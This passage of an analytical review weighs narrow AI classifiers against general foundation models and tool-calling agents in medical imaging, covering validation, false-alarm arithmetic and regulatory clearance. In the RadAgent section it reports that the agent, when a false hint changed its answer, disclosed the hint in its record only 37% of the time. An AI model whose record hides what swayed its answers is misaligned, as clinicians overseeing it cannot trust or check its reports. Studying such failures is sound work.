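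Kim (2026), writing in a law journal, argues that the 510(k) route itself is flawed because comparison with an earlier device cannot account for the particular risks of AI. Anyone who defends narrow classifiers by citing their clearances has to answer this objection. Citing IDx-DR is not enough, because it went through the De Novo route and had its own trial.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a harder case for the argument because it met most of the conditions and still performed poorly. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The first version was a regression formula with fixed coefficients, so it was both narrow and locked. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

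In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms.

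One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributed their different results to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical use. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a higher threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but could only add to missed cases.

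Locking had kept the formula the same, but the patients and the definition of the disease could still change. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. So a locked model's tested rates are a guide only where the patients and the definitions resemble those in the test.

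Defenders of narrow classifiers can reasonably reply that the Michigan researchers could catch the failure because the model predicts one condition and gives its prediction as a number. Even the dispute with Epic was over a definition that both sides could state. Epic then rebuilt the model, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis and training it on each hospital's own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still needs local checks, because catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

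The reply shows that outsiders can check a narrow claim, but not that anyone did so before patients depended on it. Three years passed between the model's release and the Michigan test. In August 2025, when the replacement had been available for almost three years, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original, by Epic's count. Not every hospital can run a test like Michigan's, either. Members of the American College of Radiology told the College that most radiology practices, especially small ones, may lack the resources to verify a product's performance.

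### Findings that are not on the list

A narrow classifier gives no warning about a disease it was not built to detect. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software returned a negative result for six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the six might have had glaucoma. The software also returned a negative result for 13 other patients with signs that can point to macular degeneration.

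The usual defence is that everyone knows in advance that a narrow classifier does not report conditions outside its scope. The FDA's warnings for IDx-DR state that it does not screen for glaucoma and that patients should see an eye specialist for that. This limitation matters less in triage software, because a radiologist still reads every scan.

This defence is weaker than it sounds for IDx-DR. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, which is the main reason for putting the software in primary care. Many of the patients who most need the specialist's exam are therefore the least likely to have it. A test for one disease is still better for them than no exam, unless a negative result persuades them that their eyes are fine. The trial did not follow patients to see whether negative results had this effect.

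A hospital could fill the gaps with more classifiers, but each one would add false alarms. If 20 classifiers each had 95% specificity and made errors independently, a healthy person would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). At 99% specificity, the chance would be 18%. The same calculation would apply to a general model that returned 20 separate flags.

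## The case for replacing them with general models

Those gaps are the main reason people want to replace narrow classifiers. A hospital that fills the gaps one detector at a time accumulates false alarms, contracts and software to maintain, and still has nothing for diseases that no company has built a detector for. Supporters of replacement would rather have one model that covers the whole scan.

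Moor, Banerjee and colleagues made the best-known version of this proposal in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (2023). They expected general models to end up "largely replacing task-specific models". A user would give such a model a new task by describing it in plain language, such as by asking how thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound. The model would accept any mix of images, lab results and notes, and would use medical knowledge to handle cases unlike those in its training. No such model existed in 2023. The language models that showed some medical reasoning could not take images, and their answers were not reliably factual.

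In September 2025, Siddhant Dogra of NYU Langone and colleagues argued for a radiology version, which Carey describes in *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework*. Harrison.ai and Cognita, two companies that build report-drafting models, argue much the same. In *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*, Seah argues for a model that is broad within radiology but trained on hospital images, rather than for a chatbot that reads scans. Developers of "general-purpose" models mostly cannot get those images from the public web. Seah is Harrison.ai's chief medical officer, so the argument also describes the company's product.

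### Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.Rad 1.5 is the most fully documented example of what advocates of replacement want. It takes mammograms and X-rays of most parts of the body, together with text such as the clinical question and the patient's history, and can also take earlier images. It answers questions or drafts a report. It does not handle CT or MRI, and it is for research only, although its developer is seeking clearance in the US and EU, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai updates radiology foundation model*.

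*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of training. The developers first trained an existing language model further on radiology reports. They then trained an image encoder, which turns an X-ray into numbers, on about six million examples of images with their reports. The encoder had to match each image to its true description and reject false ones, which became harder to tell from the true one as training went on. Finally, the developers connected the two parts and trained the combined model on questions and answers drawn from real cases, with extra examples of rare findings.

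Harrison.ai withholds most details of how the image encoder connects to the language model, but it does mention a "bridger" with a set of slots that hold the image information before the model combines it with the question. In designs of this kind, the bridge converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can process alongside words. A second version, HR1.5+, adds a software layer that can also consult other Harrison.ai models.

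All the test results are the developers' own. The main test was 16 mock papers modelled on a British radiology fellowship exam, each with 25 abnormal X-rays and a maximum score of 125. Another language model marked the answers. HR1.5+ had a median score of 86.5, against an average pass mark of 73.2, and passed 10 of the 16 papers. Harrison.Rad 1.5 without the extra layer scored 73.5 and passed eight, though Seah's article attributes the 86.5 to Harrison.Rad 1.5. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 44 and passed none.

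The gap is large, but the comparison was uneven. The developers ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off and capped Claude Opus 4.7's answers at 100 tokens, while Harrison.Rad 1.5 was allowed 300. The exam also contained no normal X-rays. In an older format of the exam, where about half the X-rays were normal, Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed only 17 of 70 papers and HR1.5+ passed 11, though the general-purpose models again passed none. Seah calls the main exam result "a useful stress test" but doesn't consider it "the final word".

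None of these tests included a narrow classifier, so they can show that radiology training helps a general model, but not that the model should replace a cleared detector. Scientist Live's *New scientific review gives medical imaging foundation models a clinical reality test* notes that a general model may still do worse than a specialised one in a well-defined role.

### Findings nobody built a detector for

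In Empowered Patient Podcast's *How Generative Vision Language AI is Transforming Radiology* (2026), Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, contrasts yes/no classifiers with a model that writes the whole report. Such a model learns from radiologists' reports, which mention whatever the radiologist noticed, so it can learn to detect a finding without anyone building a detector for it. Moor and colleagues cite CheXzero, an early model that learned to detect dozens of diseases on chest X-rays this way. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, which opposes replacing radiologists, accepts that a complex scan covers dozens of organ systems while most tools look for one finding.

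Moor and colleagues also claimed, more boldly, that a general model could identify something absent from its training. Their example is an abnormal connection between the aorta and the gut, seen through an endoscope. The model would recognize a large blood vessel, determine its location in the body, and infer the connection from the neighbouring anatomy.

A test by Harrison.ai gives some reason for doubt. The developers used an image generator to make a chest X-ray with an apple in it. HR1.5 reported a breast prosthesis and, when challenged, repeated that answer with high confidence. An apple is not a disease, but a rare disease can resemble a common one, just as an apple resembles a prosthesis on an X-ray. The developers say that their own system screens out unfamiliar inputs, and they acknowledge that the model's confidence score is not calibrated. So the argument from breadth is much stronger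 for findings that appear in old reports than for those new to the model.

Every extra finding is another thing to check. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth said in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) that drafts could include thousands of findings and therefore have to be highly specific. For example, if a model could report 1,000 findings, each with 99.9% specificity and independent errors, a healthy patient would have a 63% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99.99% specificity, the chance would still be almost 10%.

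Measuring sensitivity is no easier. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points takes 100 positive cases per finding, so a full test would need up to 100,000 positive examples. Checking whether the draft gives the right location, severity or change since the last scan would require further testing. Blankemeier told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible".

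Supporters have several replies. Moor and colleagues wanted the software to warn users when they asked for something untested. Dogra and colleagues suggest that regulators approve a general model one function at a time. Aidoc has done something similar with First Read, whose breakthrough designation covers only four life-threatening findings. These are sensible ways to begin, but they give up much of a general model's breadth until more of its functions have been tested.

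A better reply is that a narrow classifier misses every disease outside its scope, so a general model that might catch one is an improvement, even if its chance of doing so hasn't been measured, as long as a radiologist checks the draft. That check depends on the radiologist staying alert. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that she worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Companies' acceptance figures don't remove the worry. Radiology Partners' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Acquires Cognita Imaging Inc* (2025) reports that 87–98% of Cognita's results needed "one or fewer clinically significant edits", but a draft that needs one such edit contains a clinically significant error or omission.

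### The patient's history and earlier scans

A radiologist usually knows why a doctor ordered the scan and can compare it with the last one, but narrow tools rarely use either kind of information. According to *Generalist Radiology AI Advancing Finance Operations and Care*, which summarizes the paper by Dogra and colleagues, comparison with earlier scans would stop software from repeatedly flagging the same stable abnormality, and information about a patient's operations and history would rule out some implausible readings. SIIM, a society for imaging informatics, likewise links "alert fatigue" to tools that ignore records and earlier images.

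A patient's history helps for the same reason that prevalence matters. In the earlier example, 2% of patients had the finding, and only 28% of the classifier's flags were correct. If a patient's history puts them in a group where 30% have the finding, 89% of the flags in that group are correct, even though the software is no better at interpreting the image.

Clinical context can also hide a model's weakness in reading images. Mall and colleagues gave four systems a chest X-ray with many metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere). From the image alone, HR1.5+ identified the metastases, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 all suggested pneumonia. When the developers added that the patient was having chemotherapy for gestational trophoblastic disease, a group of tumours that arise from pregnancy, Gemini and Claude reported metastases, but GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia.

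The descriptions of the image changed along with the diagnosis. Claude's "patchy and hazy opacities" became nodules of varying sizes. In its second report, Claude also wrote that there was no central venous catheter, although one was visible on the X-ray. If the developers had tested only with the history, they would have marked both new diagnoses correct and missed the problem. A patient with the same history who had pneumonia might then get a false report of spreading cancer. Harrison.ai chose this single case, but *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) takes up the same concern.

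Seah's answer is to train on far more medical images, because "reasoning cannot surface a finding it never saw in the image". To check whether their model uses the image, the developers also made heatmaps of the areas that most influenced its answers and compared them with areas marked in public datasets. On chest X-rays, the heatmap fell in the right place 90.2% of the time, although only 61.2% of the answers were correct. The developers take this as evidence that the model does rely on the image.

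Their fracture results suggest the opposite. The model answered correctly in 90.2% of cases, but only 78.7% of the heatmaps fell on the fracture, so in at least 11.5% of cases the model gave the right answer while the heatmap missed the injury. The developers acknowledge that heatmaps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, and neither result is conclusive.

### Fewer labelled cases

A developer building a detector for a rare disease from scratch needs many labelled scans of it, and there may not be enough in the world. *Artificial intelligence in aortic CT angiography* explains that a general model needs fewer because it has already learned general visual features from unlabelled scans. It needs the labelled scans mainly to learn what distinguishes the disease.

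The evidence for this argument is fairly good. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a comparison in which the real advantage of foundation models over task-specific ones was that they performed reasonably well on new tasks with few or no new labels. Zhong and colleagues found that adapted general-purpose models often matched or beat adapted medical ones on unfamiliar types of medical image, but they caution that large models' pretraining data may have included some of the test images.

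Pretraining reduces the number of cases needed to train a model, but not the number needed to test it. If a test includes only 20 patients with the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A company could therefore produce a detector for a very rare disease long before anyone could tell how well it works.

Moor and colleagues went further and proposed that hospitals adapt a model without retraining it, by putting examples in the prompt. These might be a few X-rays from a new scanner or the histories of ten patients with an emerging infection. This would be very useful in an outbreak, but the hospital would be using the model in a way its maker had never tested. Locking the weights would not prevent that, because the examples are part of the input.

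### One purchase instead of dozens

Dogra and colleagues, in the paper covered by Radiology Business' *Experts push for new generalist radiology AI models*, write that some vendors charge up to $100,000 for a single AI tool. At that price, ten tools would cost $1 million and still cover only a small part of a radiologist's work. They warn that hospitals "may find it cheaper to hire an additional radiologist". Staff also have to check each tool's security and hardware needs, test it on local scans and monitor it afterwards. *The Inflection Point for AI in Radiology* (Siddiqui, 2026) calls standalone specialised tools nearly obsolete.

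The argument is convincing for buying and installing software, but less so for testing and monitoring it. A broad system needs only one contract, but its accuracy on fractures is a poor guide to its accuracy on lung nodules, so someone still has to track both. Dogra and colleagues agree that monitoring remains essential, though they expect general models to adapt more easily when scanners or patients change. Hospitals can also get some of the savings without free text, since Aidoc's cleared product already covers 11 findings in one purchase. Until the FDA authorizes a drafting product, companies cannot sell one in the US, so hospitals have no market price to compare with the $100,000.

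### Upgrading every task at once

If 50 detectors share one base model, a better base can improve all 50, including detectors for rare diseases that no company would update individually. Moor and colleagues noted that the language model GPT-3 powered more than 300 apps within months of its release. They also warned that any flaw in a base model would spread to everything built on it.

Harrison.ai's results allow a rough check. HR1 is the previous model, HR1.5 is the improved one, and HR1.5+ is HR1.5 with the extra layer of software.

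| Test | HR1 | HR1.5 | HR1.5+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock exam, papers passed | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Older exam format, papers passed | 10.0% | 24.3% | 15.7% |
| Diagnosis, multiple choice | 75.3% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| Normal or abnormal | 81.9% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Left or right side | 68.7% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Mixed questions, all body parts | 64.3% | 66.6% | 46.6% |
| Mammography | 64.9% | 64.9% | 77.8% |

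The step from HR1 to HR1.5 supports the argument. No score in the table fell, and accuracy on left and right rose by almost 17 points. The extra layer in HR1.5+ had much less consistent effects, raising the mammography score by 13 points but lowering the score on mixed questions by 20. A hospital that chose HR1.5+ for its exam results and used it to sort normal X-rays from abnormal ones would have a worse tool than before.

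Mall and colleagues attribute the losses partly to longer, more detailed answers, which lowered scores on normal X-rays, and partly to faults in the automatic scoring. Results on one set of chest reports support the second explanation. HR1.5+ scored lower than HR1.5 under automatic scoring (43.1% against 49.7%) but higher when a language model judged the findings (73.0% against 68.9%). But faulty scoring is a poor explanation for the drop in multiple-choice diagnosis, and chance is not a plausible one with 13,390 questions.

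With separate classifiers, an update to the fracture detector cannot change the results of the mammography tool. Supporters of general models reply that upgrades can be tested before anyone accepts them. Seah says that Harrison.ai validates and locks each version before release. Dogra and colleagues want the FDA to extend change control plans to broad systems. Such a plan could protect patients if it set a minimum result for every task, since performance on one task can fall while the average stays good. The maker of IDx-DR could check its update against stored data from one trial of one disease, but the maker of a report-drafting system would need a comparable set of cases for every finding it wanted to protect.

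## The case for combining the two

Keeping a stored test set for every finding is manageable when a product reports only a few. Some companies and researchers therefore think hospitals can combine narrow classifiers with general models. One way is to put a general model inside a product that returns only items from a fixed list, and the FDA has cleared several such products. The other is to have a language model take a doctor's request, run narrow classifiers as tools and explain their results. Most systems of the second kind are still in research.

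### Aidoc's 11 findings

The best-documented fixed-list product is Aidoc's triage software for CT scans, which the FDA cleared in January 2026. According to the FDA's public summary (2026), the software's predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, also came from a locked foundation model, so the agency was comparing one general model with another.

For every finding it suspects, the software sends clinicians an alert with a small grey preview of one slice. The preview has no marks on it and carries a warning not to use it for diagnosis, so the clinician has to open the original scan. The software never takes a scan out of the normal queue or moves it down. (A scan that jumps ahead still makes the others wait slightly longer, which adds up if many of the jumps are mistakes.)

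Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists decided which scans had it. Many scans appeared in more than one test, so the 11 tests used 1,769 different scans, not 3,080. All were "distinct in time or center" from the training scans, so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training data. That possibility makes the tests less informative about performance at a hospital new to Aidoc.

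| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | False flags / scans without the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.999 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 2 / 134 |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 0.992 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 6 / 141 |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 3 / 139 |
| Intestinal ischaemia or gas in the bowel wall | 0.988 | 96.6% | 96.3% | 5 / 134 |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 0.986 | 94.0% | 96.9% | 4 / 130 |
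| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 5 / 126 |
| Large bowel obstruction | 0.996 | 97.9% | 99.3% | 1 / 135 |
| Spleen injury | 1.00 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 2 / 140 |
| Liver injury | 0.999 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 2 / 140 |
| Kidney injury | 0.998 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 1 / 140 |
| Pelvic fracture | 0.989 | 96.5% | 96.4% | 5 / 137 |

Performance on every finding exceeded Aidoc's goals of an AUC above 0.95 and a sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Aidoc also reported results for each finding at four thresholds besides the default one in the table, including two at the extremes of sensitivity and specificity. At all of them, the 95% confidence intervals for both measures stay above 80%.

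Alerts took 45 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds for the predicate. The delay is minor given the ten more findings, but the false flags are a more serious drawback.

### How false flags add up

Each row of the table looks good by itself, but a hospital gets all 11 checks at once. As with the 20 imaginary classifiers earlier, if the errors are independent, the chance that a scan with none of the findings escapes a flag is the product of the specificities:

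0.985 × 0.957 × 0.978 × 0.963 × 0.969 × 0.960 × 0.993 × 0.986 × 0.986 × 0.993 × 0.964 ≈ 0.763

About 24% of clean scans would get at least one false flag, even though no single check falsely flags more than 4.3% of them.

The errors may well not be independent. A scan that is hard to read, perhaps because of recent surgery, could set off several false flags at once, which would reduce the number of scans affected. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, only the 4.3% of scans with a false abscess flag would have any false flag. If they never overlapped, the figure would be the sum of the 11 error rates, 26.6%. The estimate of 24% is therefore close to the worst case. Aidoc could replace it with a direct count on scans without any of the findings, but the FDA's summary doesn't include one.

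The test also had few negative scans, at most 141 for each finding, because about half the scans were positive. The whole calculation rests on 36 false flags, so, allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 17% to 30%. Aidoc's negative scans included patients with cancer, injuries and inflammatory disease, so a hospital that scans healthier people might see fewer false flags.

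A hospital can reduce the false flags by changing the thresholds. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 scans have one of the findings. At the default thresholds the software would flag about 97 of those, along with 213 of the 900 clean scans, so about 31% of the flagged scans would have something to find. The same sum for the two extreme settings gives very different results:

| Setting | Sensitivity, by finding | Clean scans with a false flag | Flagged scans that have a finding |
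|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity | 94.8–100% | 56% | 16% |
| Default | 94.0–99.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Highest specificity | 87.7–96.6% | 3.5% | 75% |

The results in the last row are probably too optimistic. That row's setting raised no false flags for seven of the findings, but the test had about 130 negative scans for each finding, so the true false-flag rate for each could be nearly 3%. If it were 1% for each of the seven, about 10% of clean scans would get a flag.

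False alarms would add up in the same way with narrow classifiers, but hospitals are more likely to have this problem with general models, which make long lists of findings easy to build. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* records a second Aidoc product, from early 2026, that adds collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fracture or dislocation. Its specificities range from 95.9% to 99.3%. If a hospital ran both products on the same scans, the estimated share of clean scans with at least one false alarm would rise from 24% to 32%.

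### a2z and DeepHealth

The FDA had cleared a similar product, a2z-Unified-Triage, six weeks before Aidoc's. It returns a yes or no for each of seven findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including acute pancreatitis and free air (air that has escaped into the abdomen). Its predicate was the Annalise software for brain bleeds.

The a2z founders describe their model as general, but the FDA's summary does not. In Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025), co-founder Pranav Rajpurkar says the company set out to build "a generalist system that could scale across conditions". Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) also infers that the model is general, because the summary emphasizes varied hospitals and keeping training and test patients separate. That is weak evidence, because any careful maker of a narrow classifier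 would emphasize the same things.

The a2z test was better suited than Aidoc's to measuring combined false flags. According to Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*, a2z used 675 scans from 12 sites and checked every scan for all seven findings. Each finding was present in 11% to 17% of the scans, which left at least 563 negatives for each. At the balanced thresholds (or, for a swollen kidney, the only threshold listed), the same calculation gives about 29% of clean scans at least one false flag. Free air contributes the most, with a specificity of 88.6%, and without it the figure would be 20%. Since a2z ran all seven checks on the same scans, it could have counted the true share directly, but the summary doesn't report that either.

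The clearance includes a change control plan that sets a minimum result for every finding. The company may retrain the model and even change parts of the network's design without a new submission, as long as every finding passes a retest. But the minimums are low. For small bowel obstruction, sensitivity and specificity need only exceed 80%, so an update could cut sensitivity from 88.9% to 81% and still pass.

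DeepHealth's Chest XRay, cleared in September 2026, covers four categories of abnormality: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities of the pleural space, and abnormalities in the central chest. These categories are broader than Aidoc's findings. A collapsed lung, for example, is only one kind of pleural abnormality, so accuracy for the whole category could hide a weakness on one disease within it. Imaging Technology News reports that customers in Europe already use the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year, but its report gives no accuracy figures, and wide use is no substitute for them.

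Unlike the two triage products, Chest XRay marks the image. In its analysis of a2z, Innolitics argues that triage is easier to defend because it changes when a radiologist looks at a scan, not what the radiologist sees. A box on the image can draw attention to a false finding or away from a real one. So even with a short list of outputs, the harm from each error depends on how the hospital uses those outputs.

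### Language models that call classifiers

In the other arrangement, the language model coordinates other tools. The pathology review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* describes it as a controller that reads the case, runs validated tools and drafts a summary for a person to check. The model doesn't have to interpret the scan or slide itself. Such a system is often called an agent because it chooses its own steps.

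Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, built an agent for cancer care around GPT-4. Its tools included narrow classifiers that check microscope slides for mutations in two genes, KRAS and BRAF, and for a type of genetic instability that affects treatment. Another model outlined tumours on scans. GPT-4 could also use a calculator, web searches and a database of cancer mutations, and it retrieved passages from about 6,800 medical documents before answering. In one case, it used the outlining model on scans from two dates, then calculated from the areas that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14.

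Four experts graded GPT-4's work with tools on 20 simulated patients. It made 56 of the 64 required tool calls correctly and missed the other eight. Its answers covered 95 of the 109 points the experts expected (87.2%), compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. Of its 245 statements, 16 were wrong and another six were potentially harmful.

The improvement is large, but the study can't show how much of it came from the classifiers, because GPT-4 alone had neither the tools nor the documents. Ferber and colleagues also trained and tested the slide classifiers on data from a single public collection, and they expect a working product to use better-validated ones. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* treats the study as a demonstration of technical feasibility, not of clinical effectiveness.

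Other arguments also support this design. Ferber and colleagues point out that each tool can be validated, updated and approved separately, and that a doctor can inspect each tool's output. A hospital with a good classifier for one mutation could keep it, along with its known error rates, and still get an answer that takes the rest of the patient's record into account. The design also means that no single company would need access to every kind of medical data.

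*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for chest CT. One co-author, Michael Moor, was first author of the 2023 paper predicting that general models would largely replace task-specific ones. In RadAgent, a language model starts from a draft report by CT-Chat, a vision-language model, and works through a checklist using ten tools, including a classifier for 18 chest diseases and software that outlines organs. The researchers trained the language model by trial and error, rewarding it for accurate reports and sensible sequences of tool calls.

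They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is high only when both sensitivity and positive predictive value are high:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

Averaged over the 18 diseases, RadAgent's score was 5.8 percentage points higher than CT-Chat's, a relative gain of 35.4%. Those figures imply a rise from about 16% to about 22%, so the reports improved but were still poor. Because the main comparison was with CT-Chat and not with the disease classifier alone, it doesn't show whether a hospital that already has the classifier would gain accuracy by adding a language model.

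RadAgent keeps a record of its steps, meant to show radiologists where each finding came from. To test this, the researchers added hints to the requests for 1,000 scans. Some hints were false, such as a suggestion that a scan showed calcified arteries when it didn't. RadAgent kept 83.7% of its originally correct answers when given a false hint, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat. But when a hint did change its answer, RadAgent mentioned the hint in its record or report only 37.0% of the time, and CT-Chat never did. A radiologist relying on RadAgent's record would therefore miss the reason for most of these changes.

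Results were less favourable in a study of real patients. In *End-to-End PET/CT Interpretation and Quantification with an LLM-Orchestrated AI Agent*, Choi, Bae and Na (2026) tested an agent on the scans of 170 people with lung cancer. PET/CT combines a CT scan with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, which many tumours absorb. The agent chose the right images, ran the tools and drafted a report in every case. It found the main tumour in all 170 patients. It was less accurate at detecting spread to the lymph nodes, with a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 39.4%.

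At that specificity, doctors could learn very little from the result. According to the clinical reports, 58% of all the patients had affected nodes, compared with 66% of those the agent called positive. For distant spread, the agent was right in 66.5% of patients, while a system that always answered "no spread" would have been right in 72.4%. Some of the errors probably came from Gemini, the general model that interpreted the images after a specialised tool had outlined the suspicious areas. Choi and colleagues conclude that coordinating tools does not remove their individual weaknesses.

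### Testing the choice of tool

An obvious objection to these agents is that a classifier's known error rates apply only when the agent runs it. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of cases. If the agent calls the classifier 87.5% of the time, as GPT-4 did with the tools in the cancer study, and always passes on the result correctly, the system catches about 83% (0.875 × 0.95). The classifier's FDA summary would still list 95%. The success rate of calls also depends heavily on the language model. When Ferber and colleagues gave the same cases to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, two open models of the time, only 39.1% and 7.8% of the required calls succeeded.

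A classifier's mistake can also affect every later step. In *EviAgent* (2026), a system that writes reports on chest X-rays, the classifier first lists the diseases it detects. The language model then centres its search for locations and background knowledge on that list, so it is unlikely to check for a disease the classifier missed.

Choosing a tool can itself become a classification task with a fixed list of options and a measurable error rate. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) had decision models choose from a catalogue of 157 research tools plus "none of these". Across 1,952 requests, some of which no tool could serve, the best version chose the right tool or correctly declined 97.0% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the best conventional agent running on a local computer.

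The agents differed more in how they filled in each tool's settings. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the language models' calls contained at least one invented value, such as a file path or a setting the user had never given. The decision models' 10,888 calls contained none, because these models could only pick values from the request or the tool's documentation, though they could still pick the wrong one.

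This is good evidence that the choice of tool can be tested, but it doesn't yet show that the choice is safe in a hospital. Most of the requests came from a set made for the study and gave explicit instructions, as a researcher might. A doctor's note may not mention the test the patient needs, so the agent would have to work out that a classifier was relevant. GPT-4 missed eight calls at that step.

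As another solution, Roschewitz and colleagues suggest that once training has revealed a good order for using the tools, developers could turn it into a fixed workflow. Regulators could then ask for a study of the whole system. A fixed workflow would make the agent much easier to test, but it would remove some of the flexibility that justified using an agent, and it conflicts with the promise that hospitals can swap tools freely. RadAgent learned to work with one set of ten tools, and its developers warn that it may do worse when the set changes and might need retraining. Updating a single classifier could therefore mean testing the whole agent again, even if the new classifier is better by itself.

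### Giving up breadth

The opposite objection applies to the fixed-list products. If Aidoc's base model can recognize a twelfth disease, patients don't benefit until that disease is on a list.

Innolitics says clearance requires this: "the model can be broad, but the cleared device has to be narrow." The list can grow, as Aidoc's second product shows, and a2z says it won't stop at seven. DeepHealth expects its base model to speed up work on more findings. A company that keeps its base model fixed can add a new module without changing the results of the old ones, which avoids upgrades that help one task but harm another.

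Adding findings this way is slow, however. Aidoc's second product needed its own submission and another 772 scans for just four findings. The a2z change control plan covers improvements to the seven existing findings but not the addition of new ones. Companies will also tend to choose common emergencies, for which they can find enough positive scans and buyers, so rare diseases could go uncovered for a long time.

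An agent's language model can still comment on matters that no tool covers. Ferber and colleagues suggest that the agent could fall back on its own medical knowledge where no satisfactory tool exists. That would restore the breadth of a general system, but the same answer would then mix tested and untested results. A doctor would have to know which sentences came from a classifier with a measured error rate and which came from the language model alone.

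## Radiology: how the two compare on the same task

A doctor would have less reason to worry about those untested sentences if general models read scans as well as narrow classifiers do. The direct way to test this is to give both systems the same scans and the same question, but hardly any radiology studies have done so. Most published comparisons test only the general model and take the narrow classifier's score from an earlier paper.

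### GPT-5 on mammograms

The largest published gaps between the two kinds of system are in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Emory University. The team gave GPT-5 mammograms from four public collections, without worked examples or extra training. They generated the questions automatically from each collection's records, asking for instance whether a finding suggested cancer. GPT-5 reasoned in writing, then had to choose one lettered answer. The team compared its results with accuracies that other researchers had reported for specialised models on the same collections.

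| Collection and question | GPT-5 | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| EMBED, malignancy | 52.8% | 82.3% (Mammo-CLIP) |
| InBreast, BI-RADS grade | 36.9% | 90.6% (a multi-scale network) |
| CMMD, malignancy | 55.0% | 79.7% (HybMNet) |
| CBIS-DDSM, malignancy | 58.2% | 82.0% (PHYSnet) |

(BI-RADS is the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks.)

The gap is probably real, but these figures are a poor guide to its size. Florea and colleagues picked equal numbers of cases for each answer. If the malignancy question was yes-or-no, guessing would have scored 50%, so GPT-5 did little better than guessing on EMBED. The specialised models had their own test procedures, and a different mix of cases changes what a score means. On a set where 80% of the findings are benign, a model that always answers "benign" scores 80%. Florea and colleagues advise caution for similar reasons.

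It is unclear which task the 90.6% refers to. The results section presents it as accuracy on BI-RADS grades, but the discussion lists it among malignancy scores without naming the task. If it is a malignancy score, the comparable GPT-5 figure is 35.0%, which makes the comparison no more favorable to GPT-5.

Some of the specialised models aren't strictly narrow classifiers, either. Mammo-CLIP is a contrastive model, meaning it matches images with descriptions. Its row of the table therefore mostly shows the value of training on mammograms, which a general model can also get through the kind of light fine-tuning that Zhong and colleagues tested.

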